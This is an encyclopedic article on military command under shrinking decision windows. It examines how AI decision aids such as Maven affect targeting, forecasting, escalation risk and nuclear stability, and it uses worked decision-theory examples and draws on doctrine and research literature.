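# Military command under shrinking decision time with AI decision aids

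## Command, decision windows and AI decision aids

An AI decision aid is software that uses artificial intelligence to help a person decide by gathering data, describing or forecasting a situation, or proposing actions. Official texts call it an AI decision-support system. Commanders have less time than they once had because weapons fly faster and sensors send headquarters more reports than officers can read, so armed forces are adopting these aids. Some advocates expect the aids to do more than speed up staff work. They predict that commanders who used to respond to what they saw will increasingly act on what a machine forecasts, and that armies will have to rewrite their doctrine (the official account of how they mean to fight) and reorganise their headquarters to suit. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how command already works and which parts of it take the most time.

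### Commanders, staffs and plans

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over a force to accomplish a mission. Command gives one person the legal authority to use the force and makes that person answerable for the result. Control is mostly the work of collecting, processing, displaying and passing on information so that the commander can direct the force and its parts can coordinate. The joint US definition, which the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024) reproduces, also covers the people, equipment, communications, facilities and procedures that a commander uses. An AI decision aid is part of control. It can change what a commander knows and how soon, but the commander remains responsible for the order, because the Army lets commanders delegate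 authority but not responsibility.

Commanders of battalions (several hundred soldiers) and larger units have a staff of officers who track the situation, draft plans, turn decisions into orders and check how the operation is going. A large staff works on several time periods at once. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes the headquarters of a US Army division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. One cell controls the current fight, another prepares the next one, and a plans cell works on what comes after that. Some divisions have more than 580 authorised staff posts, but the plans cell has nine people and the cell preparing the next fight has five.

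They produce a course of action, a candidate plan specifying which forces do what, where and when. The U.S. Army turns a mission into an order through a seven-step sequence called the military decision-making process. The Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists the steps as receipt of mission, mission analysis, course-of-action development, analysis, comparison and approval, and orders production. The staff learns of a task and works out how much time it has. It studies what the task demands, drafts several plans, plays each one out against the enemy's likely moves and compares the results. In the sixth step the commander picks a plan, and the staff then writes it up as an order.

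Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell can complete all seven steps in about two days, and calls doing so every day unrealistic. Extra people would not remove all of the delay, because nobody can analyse a plan before someone has drafted it. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, gives a rule of thumb that a headquarters should use at most a third of the available time and leave the rest to subordinate units, which must do their own planning. A division that receives its mission 48 hours before an attack should therefore issue its order within 16 hours. A brigade under it then has 32 hours, and should spend no more than about 11 of them before issuing its own order. If the division finishes sooner, every level below it has more time. When time is too short even for this, staffs abbreviate the process or use a quicker one that adjusts an existing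 order.

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) argues that forces will have to run the seven steps on ever shorter timescales, to exploit brief openings or to adapt when risks change. It is less clear where they would save the time. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, blame clerical work: planners reconcile spreadsheets by hand, and unconnected systems delay the sharing of information. Software could plausibly take over much of that work. Harrell complains instead that divisions have too few full-time planners and try to draft and analyse a plan in the same meeting. A decision aid alone does not fix either problem.

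### Mission command and multi-domain operations

A much older remedy for lack of time is to let whoever is closest decide. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and the end state it should reach, together called the intent, and leaves subordinates to choose how to fulfil it. The U.S. Army traces the idea to nineteenth-century Prussia and to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, who held that no plan is at all certain beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. A 1905 American regulation directed officers to avoid detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived, or when they could not fully forecast the conditions in which others would carry it out. Mission command is thus partly a way of coping with bad forecasts. Current doctrine requires subordinates to depart from an order if they cannot reach the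 commander, or would lose a fleeting opportunity by waiting, provided they stay within the intent.

Under the same doctrine, senior commanders should anticipate events through branches, which are alternatives that planners prepare in case events turn out differently, and sequels, which are follow-on operations that depend on how the present one ends. Forecasting is therefore already an ordinary part of command. It is hard to predict how better forecasts or fuller displays would affect mission command. Matei and Reed think AI can strengthen local initiative by giving each level of command only the information it needs, but they also warn that the visibility AI provides may tempt senior commanders to closely supervise every tactical decision.

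Multi-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space, cyber and electromagnetic action, increase the need for coordination. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) outlines a version in which US forces first use capabilities from any domain to penetrate and break up an enemy's layered long-range missiles and air defences, and then exploit the gap. A ground commander may therefore need a satellite, a cyber unit and another service's aircraft to act within the same few minutes, and arranging that takes time and working communications. The Congressional Research Service cites critics who say the concept takes assured connectivity for granted. The Army replies that its wargames against major powers already assume broken and intermittent links. The same dispute applies to any decision aid that needs a live data feed.

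### Boyd's loop

Military writers usually discuss the speed of decisions in terms of the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, the work of US Air Force pilot John Boyd (1920–1997). In the popular version, two opponents go through the same four steps and the quicker one wins. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, treats this as an over-simplification of Boyd's work. Boyd is partly responsible for it. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was using the term by the mid-1970s without writing down what it meant, and was still describing a straight sequence in 1989. *The OODA Loop and Lean* dates Boyd's sketch of the loop to 28 June 1995.

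In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd draws the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop with orientation as its largest part. Orientation is roughly what a person makes of the situation, and Boyd builds it from cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that join them. He labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, and feedback from both returns to observation. The drawing is more than a single circuit, because two other arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", leave orientation. One goes back to observation, because what people already believe influences where they look. The other goes straight to action without a decision, as when a practised crew responds to a familiar threat without weighing options.

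On this picture, a crew that understands events well can act very fast, but a mistaken understanding leads to the wrong action sooner. Whether speed wins is a separate question, and harder to answer than the slogan suggests. The picture is more immediately useful for understanding decision aids, because software that ranks targets or shades a map by the enemy's likely routes mainly affects orientation, before anyone makes a decision.

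### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for deciding once the time needed to detect, report and carry out an action has come off the time available. For a threat that approaches at constant speed, with the clock starting at detection, it is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{window} = \frac{\text{distance at detection}}{\text{speed}} - t_{\text{identify and report}} - t_{\text{carry out}}$$

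In this example with invented numbers, a radar detects a threat 300 km away. Identifying and reporting it takes one minute, and carrying out the order takes another.

| Speed of threat | Time to arrival | Identify and report | Carry out the order | Decision window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 km/h | 22.5 min | 1 min | 1 min | 20.5 min |
| 6,000 km/h | 3 min | 1 min | 1 min | 1 min |

The second threat is 7.5 times as fast as the first, but its window is 20.5 times shorter, because the two minutes do not shrink with the flight time. At 9,000 km/h there would be no window.

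The fixed minutes also determine how much an aid helps. Software that halves the time for identifying and reporting would save thirty seconds against either threat, which is barely noticeable against the slow one but lengthens the decision window by half against the fast one. Detecting the fast threat at 600 km would help more, because its flight would then last six minutes and leave the commander four to decide. A forecast that an attack is likely can also help if it leads crews to ready their launchers beforehand, since some of the work is then done before the threat is detected.

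The example overstates the defender's time, because a real interception has to happen some way before arrival and identification can take much longer when the attacker uses decoys. A commander who needs forty seconds to read and check a machine's recommendation also has at most twenty seconds of the one-minute window left to think.

Most military decisions allow far more time than this. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement or battle, and their windows run from seconds to hours. Operational decisions arrange battles into a campaign, and their windows are typically days. Harrell wants planners to give enough detail for staffs to request supporting effects 72 to 96 hours before they need them, which fits the roughly 72-hour cycle on which air forces assign missions. Strategic decisions settle the aims of a war and the largest commitments of force. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025),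 in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, recall Dwight Eisenhower's order to invade France in 1944, which depended on hundreds or more interrelated factors. Tides, cloud, wind and moonlight all had to be right at the same time, so the window depended more on natural conditions than on the speed of any weapon.

Higher levels of command usually have more time to decide, but a head of government who learns of incoming nuclear missiles has only minutes to make a strategic decision. Decision windows still differ enough between settings that evidence from one applies poorly to another. An aid that helps an air-defence crew with one minute to decide may do nothing for a campaign planner with two days, whose difficulty is more likely to be judging what the enemy wants.

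### Advice and autonomous weapons

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sort the tasks that governments and companies propose for decision aids into three groups: awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning and execution includes generating courses of action and pairing weapons with targets. Prediction ranges from a vehicle's maintenance needs to the odds that a course of action will succeed. Products often span more than one group. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, lets US users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes in one interface (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

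An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision aid, selects and engages targets itself once a person has activated it. Probasco and colleagues likewise distinguish decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last phase or steering a drone swarm. The distinction depends on whether a person makes a decision between the machine's output and the use of force. A system that recommends a strike is a decision aid if an officer has to choose to order it, even if the strike is lethal.

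In practice, the line between advising a commander and acting can blur. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of assistants built on large language models that analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and also send commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. Time pressure also blurs the line, because an officer who has one minute to decide and cannot check the recommendation in that time may do little more than formally approve it.

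### From observed events to predicted ones

The claim under test is that command is moving from reacting to observed events toward acting on predicted ones. Both supporters and critics describe this shift. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from the US National Defense University, counts predictive analysis among the capabilities behind "an evolution in the character of command", in which people keep judgment and accountability. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, published a warning that threats that outpace human judgment are turning the OODA loop into a "predict-act" vector, a one-way process without the feedback that lets a loop correct itself. Their agreement does not show that the shift is happening or that acting on predictions works.

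The claim is also vague because "acting" can mean either preparing, which readies an option that the commander can still cancel, or committing, which uses force or gives up an alternative. Staffs that write branches and sequels have long prepared for forecast events, so the claim is modest and fairly easy to believe if it means only that they will do more of this with better tools. Anticipatory command in the full sense includes committing before the forecast event has appeared.

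"Predicted" is just as ambiguous. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Air defenders have always fired at where a missile will be, which is reasonable because its flight follows physical laws. It is harder to predict where an enemy commander will send a reserve brigade tomorrow, because the enemy may not have decided yet and has every reason to mislead. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that commanders commit forces based on predictions about human behaviour.

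Several kinds of evidence bear on whether AI decision aids help commanders when time is short, but none is sufficient alone. Theory can predict when acting early should help, and prototypes show what the software can produce. Staff trials measure whether plans are produced faster and whether they are any good. Experiments on human judgement test whether people notice when the machine is wrong, which the trials can miss. Wargames put officers, and recently language models, into crises that nobody could stage for real. Only wartime use tests the aids against an enemy who is trying to defeat them, but the records are patchy and often come from the armies and companies that want the aids to succeed.

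## The theory of speed and of acting on predictions

### The case for speed

The idea that the faster side wins began with fighter aircraft. Boyd starts from a plane that can gain energy, lose it and turn more quickly than its opponent, which lets its pilot choose when to fight and make an attacker overshoot. Boyd then extends the idea to war as a whole, arguing that a side looks unpredictable if it works at a faster tempo than its enemy or, better still, gets inside the enemy's OODA loop. The enemy's picture of events is out of date by the time it forms, so the enemy overreacts, underreacts or reacts to the wrong thing. Boyd's examples include American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in the Korean War and the German offensive of 1940.

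In this theory, speed matters because it confuses the enemy. A force can gain the advantage by making its own decisions faster or by slowing the enemy's. Jamming and decoys slow the enemy's decisions without requiring the force's own staff to work faster.

Recent writers put more weight on a force's own speed. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, call visualising the battlefield and acting faster than the opponent "the new theory of victory". Annett (2026), in the National Defense University essay *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, predicts that differences in the capability and speed of decision-making will be decisive. In Annett's account, opposing sides fight over "decision-space", roughly the choices open to each. A force that filters information, ranks its options and commits sooner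 can reduce the enemy's choices and make its actions more predictable. Modern War Institute's *The Clarity Fallacy* bases its case for speed on the everyday pressures of leadership. Leaders under constant observation worry about how a decision will look as well as whether it is right, and an adversary willing to accept a partial picture can act while they try to manage both.

The argument is sound within limits, but the advantage comes from being faster than the opponent. Suppose an attacker needs 40 minutes to cross a river and move on, and the defender needs 30 minutes to notice and strike the crossing point. If the attacker cuts its time to 25 minutes, the strike hits empty ground. A further cut to 15 gains much less. If the defender then buys similar software and responds in 12 minutes, the attacker loses the advantage and both sides have less time to think. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop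 with AI* (Daniels, 2021) points out that near-peer competitors can get similar capabilities, and objects that the emphasis on speed ignores AI's limitations.

### Speed with a wrong picture

Boyd's work is hard to cite in support of winning by automating the loop. In the same briefings, he warns that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos. He also criticizes the US military for responding to its failures in the evacuation of Saigon and at Desert One, the abandoned 1980 hostage rescue in Iran, with more sensors, computers, displays and satellites. He wanted leaders and subordinates to build a shared understanding through common experience instead. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, likewise reads Boyd as saying that the advantage comes from disrupting an adversary's orientation and that speed alone is not enough. Annett accepts part of this, expecting machines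 to do more of the orienting and calling for measures of decision quality.

*Success-Induced Orientation Collapse* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the psychologist Brandt Smith, describes how a fast force could keep acting on a wrong picture of the enemy. In Smith's scenario, a unit's targeting software finds a pattern, the first strikes succeed, and people ask fewer questions. The enemy then changes its behaviour. As results get worse, analysts adjust the settings and collect more data without asking whether the pattern still exists. Smith built a simulation to illustrate this, in which agents learn a successful strategy and keep using it after the environment changes halfway through, even as their performance collapses. Agents that question their assumptions recover sooner. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it is not evidence of how often real staffs behave this way.

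The harm done by speed depends on how quickly a unit discovers its errors. If a unit takes five days to notice that its understanding of the situation is wrong, it makes 20 misdirected strikes at four a day and 200 at forty a day. If reports on what the strikes hit also came back ten times faster, the unit might notice within half a day, after no more than 20 misdirected strikes. Decision aids are therefore especially risky when they speed up targeting but not the assessment of results.

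Software can also narrow a commander's options before the commander sees them. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines aircraft short of fuel and an AI that highlights one building on a screen full of structures and heat signatures. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but may never learn which alternatives the software filtered out. A commander with more time would face the same problem but would have time to ask about those alternatives.

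Deciding slowly also carries risks. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that a quick decision can rest on a single snapshot that is already out of date, while a deliberately slow one can come too late for the information to be useful. They do not say how a commander should balance these risks, but decision theory offers a rough answer.

### When to act on a forecast

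Take waiting until the forecast event appears as the baseline, with a value of zero. Acting early gains B if the forecast is right and costs C if it is wrong. If the forecast has probability p of being right, acting early is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, so it beats waiting when

$$pB > (1-p)C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Medicine has used this reasoning for decades, because doctors often have to treat before they are sure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same formula, with H in place of C.

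Suppose a forecast puts tomorrow's enemy attack in the north, and a commander is considering sending the only reserve brigade there tonight. If the forecast is right, the brigade arrives a few hours sooner, a gain of 2 points. If the attack comes in the south, the brigade is on the wrong side of the front, a loss of 8 points. Sending the brigade tonight is therefore worthwhile on average only if the forecast's chance of being right is above 8/(2 + 8), or 80%. At 75%, sending it loses half a point on average.

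Suppose that a crew can fire a cheap interceptor at an object that may be an incoming missile. A hit on a real missile is worth 8 and a wasted shot loses 2, so the threshold is 0.2. The crew should fire at a 30% chance, although most shots at those odds will be unnecessary. If the object might be an airliner, C is vastly larger, so the threshold rises and a 30% chance no longer justifies firing. War Room recommends that commanders demand near-certainty from predictive systems in an ambiguous crisis and accept lower confidence in fast defensive fighting. The formula supports this and implies that no single confidence setting suits both situations.

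The formula leaves out the important option of waiting a little to find out more. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that the classic model is for cases where no further diagnostic information is available. Such cases lack what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

It is easy to add to the example. Suppose a reconnaissance report will settle whether the forecast is right, and waiting for it loses d out of the benefit B. Waiting for the report is then worth p(B − d), because the commander acts only if the forecast proves correct. Acting at once is better only when

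$$p > \frac{C}{C+d}$$

With B = 8 and C = 2, if waiting for a report would reduce the benefit by one unit, the threshold for acting at once rises from 0.2 to 0.67. If the report would arrive too late to be useful, d equals B and the original formula applies. The simple threshold therefore applies to a commander who will learn nothing more before the opportunity has gone, which describes an air-defence crew much better than a campaign planner.

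Faster execution can justify a slower decision. A brigade that needs one hour to move loses less by waiting for a report than one that needs six, so its commander can wait to be surer before deciding. Some of the value of AI in planning and logistics may come from speeding up execution in this way, which gives commanders more time to decide.

Reconnaissance is rarely perfect or without risk, since the enemy may shoot down a drone or learn from its route what worries the commander. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses the same problem in medicine, where tests can be unreliable and can hurt patients. It sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A commander can likewise ignore an improbable forecast, investigate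 a plausible one and act at once on a nearly certain one.

The probability and the values of B and C are also hard to establish. A confidence score of 0.8 is a probability only if such forecasts come true about 80% of the time, and war offers few comparable cases for checking this. B and C involve lives, territory and political consequences, and software has no authority to decide how these compare. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for decision-makers who care more about harm than about an equal benefit. Counting harm double raises the interceptor crew's threshold from 0.2 to 0.33.

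### Chained forecasts, preparing and committing

Military forecasts usually depend on several things being true. Suppose a staff predicts that the enemy will attack before its fuel runs out, that it will attack tomorrow, in the north, along the main road and with its armour leading. If each of these has a 0.9 chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole forecast has a probability of

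$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

A prediction made up of five statements, each 90% reliable, will contain at least one error about two times in five if the errors are independent. If nobody knows how the errors overlap, the chance that all five statements are right could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is highest when the same mistake makes all five wrong together.

This is the main reason preparing on a forecast is easier to justify than committing force on it. Sending the reserve north gained 2 if the forecast was right and lost 8 if it was wrong. Suppose that fuelling the brigade, loading its ammunition and checking the northern road gains 0.8 if the forecast is right and loses 0.2 if it is wrong. The threshold for preparing is then 0.2. The following table shows the average value of each choice as the chain lengthens.

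| Steps at 0.9 each | Probability that all are right | Commit the reserve | Prepare the reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | +1.00 | +0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | +0.10 | +0.61 |
| 3 | 0.73 | −0.71 | +0.53 |
| 5 | 0.59 | −2.10 | +0.39 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −4.51 | +0.15 |

Committing is the better choice when the forecast looks one step ahead, but it is a losing choice by the third step. Preparing is still worthwhile at fifteen steps, when the forecast is right only about a fifth of the time. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a mistaken preparation is easy to reverse and a mistaken commitment is hard to reverse. A commander whose brigade is ready also loses less by waiting for another report.

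The branches in a modern staff's plans are an old idea. Boyd quotes the eighteenth-century French theorist Bourcet, who wanted a general to be able to switch to a second or third branch before the enemy had time to consider it. According to Boyd, Napoleon prepared variations for the enemy's probable or possible actions, then sent out spies and cavalry to confirm or eliminate them. For AI, War Room distinguishes "anticipating" from "predicting". Anticipating means mapping many possible futures and preparing for them, which the US research programme Deep Green tried to automate. Predicting means calculating one best outcome and triggering an action once its confidence score passes a preset level.

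Preparing can weaken a force. Crews who have stood ready for three nights are tired on the fourth, and a force that prepares for everything may have no reserve left. The enemy may also mistake some preparations for a commitment to act. An enemy that sees launchers leave their garrison cannot easily tell whether their commander intends to fire, and it will respond to what it sees.

### Forecasting an opponent

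Clausewitz, in Boyd's summary, described war as action against "an animate object that reacts". An enemy general may change his plans in response to a forecast of them or to the actions taken on it, which causes forecasting errors that more data does not correct. The weather over the English Channel in June 1944, by contrast, did not depend on what Eisenhower's forecasters said or on whether the fleet sailed.

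In the simplest case, an attacker can strike north or south and a defender has one reserve. The attacker succeeds wherever the reserve is absent. If the attacker favours the north, the defender's software will learn this and the defender will send the reserve there, so the attacker does better by going south. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random, and then no forecasting system is right more than half the time. Real attackers are more predictable because roads, fuel and habit limit them. But an attacker who knows that the defender is using predictive software has a reason to give up the habits it has learned.

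War Room warns that an enemy may feed false signals to sensors to trick an AI system into a pre-emptive action that suits the enemy, and that models trained on past data cannot recognize moves with no precedent. Boyd advises denying the adversary any pattern that matches one's own activity. This is a problem for the plan to push opponents onto predictable paths, because a force that responds automatically to certain signals is itself predictable to anyone who works out what they are.

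Acting on a forecast can change the outcome. If software correctly predicts an attack in the north and the defender visibly reinforces the area, the attacker may call off the attack, making the forecast look like a false alarm. It is hard to tell afterwards whether the enemy was deterred or never planned to attack, which makes the software hard to evaluate. A state that wrongly expects an attack may also provoke one by alerting its forces and alarming its neighbour. In both cases, p depends on what the commander does, so it cannot be treated as a fixed number in the threshold formula.

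AI seems able to predict what a reacting opponent will do, at least over a few seconds. War Room cites a US test aircraft, the X-62A, whose AI pilot anticipated a human opponent's manoeuvres. The laws of flight limit a pilot's options in that time. An enemy headquarters with a day to think has many more, so forecasts of its actions deserve less trust the further ahead they reach. RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025) reports critics who doubt that AI can make sound predictions about war at all, which seems too sweeping given the X-62A example.

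### Escalation at machine speed

Acting automatically on predictions becomes more dangerous when both sides do it. War Room compares the risk with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes. In the military version, a sensor fault or a planted signal causes one side's system to predict an attack and strike first. The other side's system detects a real strike and retaliates. Neither system has to malfunction after the first error, and the exchange may be over before leaders know a crisis has begun.

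The analogy with algorithmic trading fits missiles, air defences and cyber operations better than ground forces. Algorithms trade in microseconds, but an armoured brigade takes hours to move, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. A stock exchange can also suspend trading for everyone, whereas two hostile states have no authority above them that could halt both. War Room proposes making a defensive or standby posture the automatic response to uncertainty, which would help most if both sides adopted it. Wargames offer some evidence on whether players escalate in this way, though only from simulated crises.

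The worst case is nuclear. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how a fast conventional war could destabilise nuclear forces even if AI does not control them. Leaders may fear losing so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, or authorise lower commanders in advance to fire. Haste also pushes people towards intuitive judgements. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a malfunction. An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks because there are no real ones, and an officer with great confidence in it might not dismiss a false alarm as Petrov did.

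Horowitz nevertheless argues that states will differ in how much of this risk they take, depending mainly on their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether a warning is real. Automation would save it minutes it does not need, at the risk of starting a nuclear war by accident. In the threshold formula, B is small and C is enormous, so the probability required to act on a warning is close to one. A state that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first minutes has far more to gain from speed. Horowitz expects vulnerable powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting, and suggests that senior US officials may have sounded unenthusiastic about it because they are confident in their forces.

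AI could even slow a crisis down by recognising a launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to consider their reply. How well they used that time would depend on whether their trust in the system was justified. Horowitz expects militaries to go through a period of overconfidence in AI, then one of excessive distrust, before their expectations match what it can do. The period of overconfidence is the most dangerous, but distrust is harmful too if officers ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.

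The argument is persuasive about incentives, though Horowitz acknowledges that no empirical evidence settles the matter. Russia is the most obvious difficulty. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. In 2018, Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its conventional weakness relative to the United States. That is plausible, but it means that a secure arsenal is not enough by itself. Autocrats may also want fewer soldiers between themselves and a launch because they fear disobedience, and they would still have this motive if their missiles were safe from attack.

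A secure state might also automate to make its threats believable. An opponent may doubt that a human leader would order a nuclear strike, but has less reason to doubt that an automated system would launch one. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats can be more credible because they reduce human control. Horowitz's own research therefore suggests a motive for automation that does not depend on fear of a first strike.

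States could lose confidence in their ability to launch a second strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to find warheads, missiles and nuclear submarines. Horowitz replies that mobile launchers move between detection and attack, that underwater vehicles have limited power and communications, and that watching even known chokepoints would take a huge number of sensors. Rodriguez cites two researchers who argue that an attacker could hardly ever be confident that a disarming first strike would work, because nobody can test one on the real target.

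That is some reassurance about the attacker, but Horowitz's argument depends on what the defender believes, and a government may lose confidence in its submarines well before anyone can reliably find them. Horowitz concedes that the danger grows if AI and related technologies advance faster than experts assume. To show how uncertain such forecasts are, the essay cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher put AI mathematics research about 45 years away. Nine years later, AI was solving famous open problems. The reassurance about surveillance depends partly on AI progress being slow, which it has not been so far, although batteries and underwater communications may improve much more slowly.

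Keeping a human in charge of the launch decision does not remove the risk either. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in the information they use to decide. A state could keep a promise never to automate launch and still have a president who acts on false information from an AI system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that delegating to AI could lead to more rational decisions, but doubts that all nuclear powers would keep to a ban on automated launch and suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz likewise argues that the states least sure of their second strike may be the least willing to sign an agreement on human control of launch decisions.

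## How the decision aids work

A commander who acts on a forecast needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on how the software produced it. Much of the software that armed forces now use collects and displays information and does little forecasting. Every forecast starts from the same data, so these functions matter even to someone interested only in prediction.

### From a sensor to a commander's screen

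Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define an AI decision aid by six functions. It takes in data, such as sensor reports, unit positions, weather and supply records, and links them in a store that it keeps up to date. It generates information for a particular user, such as a list of threats and the units best placed to attack them. It lets users build their own displays and workflows. It automates steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending an order. It shares parts of its store with other authorised users, and it connects directly to older systems so nobody has to retype their contents.

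Prediction falls mainly under "generate", and even there many of the examples describe the present. An air defender, for example, gets a list of objects in the air that might be a threat. A logistics planner gets a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition, which is a forecast, but a fairly easy one if the software has data on how many shells each unit has and is due to fire.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a drone's video can lead to a strike. The video enters Maven along with many other feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, labels a vehicle as a possible target, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's map. An analyst checks the label. The map can also show radar, intercepted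 signals and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. If the user selects the target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the surveillance feeds. When the weapon is artillery, Maven can exchange data directly with the system that commands Army and Marine Corps guns. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Maven reading the status of the gun units and, once a person approves, sending them the target and the order to fire.

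Decision aids seem to save time mostly on tedious work such as preparing data for analysis. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is even roughly right, software could make analysts many times faster without improving anyone's judgement.

Maven's basic workflow therefore predicts very little about the enemy. It estimates what an object is and how long a weapon would take to reach it. The label can still be wrong, and in CSIS's account the main safeguard is the analyst who validates it. The rarer real targets are, the larger the share of labels that will be wrong. For example, a detector might find 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flag only 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 10 launchers and 9,990 other vehicles, it would flag about 9 launchers and 100 other vehicles,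 so only about one flag in twelve would be right. An analyst who hears that the detector is "99% accurate" on ordinary vehicles could easily expect most flags to be right.

Checking the label against the image also doesn't solve the problem of old data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because much of it sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats. The Army's supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. If an artillery battery reports 400 shells at 06:00 and fires 60 an hour, it has 160 left at 10:00, but software working from the morning report still shows 400 and may send the trucks elsewhere. Commands may also hold different versions of a target list, and a mix-up can kill civilians or friendly troops. A single shared store eliminates mismatched copies, but a wrong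 entry then reaches everybody at once, with no second copy to check it against.

### Comparing the battle with the plan

Forecasting a battle requires a model of what both sides will do next. An influential early design, Anticipatory Planning and Adaptive Execution, began with a proposal by the retired US general Wass de Czege that staffs treat planning and execution as one continuous process. John Surdu then built OpSim, a set of software monitors that compared a running operation with its plan and warned when the difference was large enough to matter. In *Anticipatory Planning with Agents Using Genetic Algorithms and Simulation*, Hill (2001) presented a prototype that also drafted new options.

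Hill's prototype stores a plan as a tree. Each node is a snapshot of the battle at a certain time, with the position and strength of every unit. Each branch holds the actions by both sides that lead from one snapshot to the next. The software uses three kinds of snapshot: the planned state at a node, the actual state according to the latest reports, and the anticipated state, which it gets by simulating forward from the actual state to the time of the node.

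Suppose the plan puts a tank company at a river crossing at 10:00 at full strength, but at 09:40 the company is behind schedule and in a firefight. The software runs the fight forward twenty minutes, because comparing the company's current position with the plan would show a deviation but not whether it matters. The simulation puts the company 3 km short of the crossing at 10:00, with four-fifths of its strength. The software compares this result with the planned state, called a node, and lowers its estimate of how likely the battle is to pass through that node. A controlling program decides where new planning is most urgent, giving priority to nodes that are likely, are close in time, and have few branches leading out of them.

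A genetic algorithm then drafts new branches. It generates semi-random plans that steer each side towards its goals, scores their outcomes, and combines and alters the better ones over several generations. In Hill's tests, it added three branches at a time: one that went well for the friendly side, one that went well for the enemy, and one in which both sides came as close as possible to their goals.

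The simulation underneath is extremely simple. When one unit fires on another for *t* minutes, the target keeps this share of its strength:

$$e^{-t \times \text{odds}/13}$$

Three minutes of fire leaves the target with 79% of its strength at even odds and 50% at three to one. Hill acknowledges that later versions would need a more sophisticated model of losses. Until then, an error in this formula affects every later node, because each simulated fight starts with the strength left from the last one.

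Hill tested the prototype on three simulated battles of increasing size. In each, the "real" battle either followed a path already in the plan, left the plan and came back, or left it for good. The software mostly worked as intended. In the largest battle, both forces moved south, although every planned path ran north. After the first update, at about five minutes, four of the five planning programs were still working on the old plan. By nine minutes, four had switched to the new situation, and by fourteen minutes all five had.

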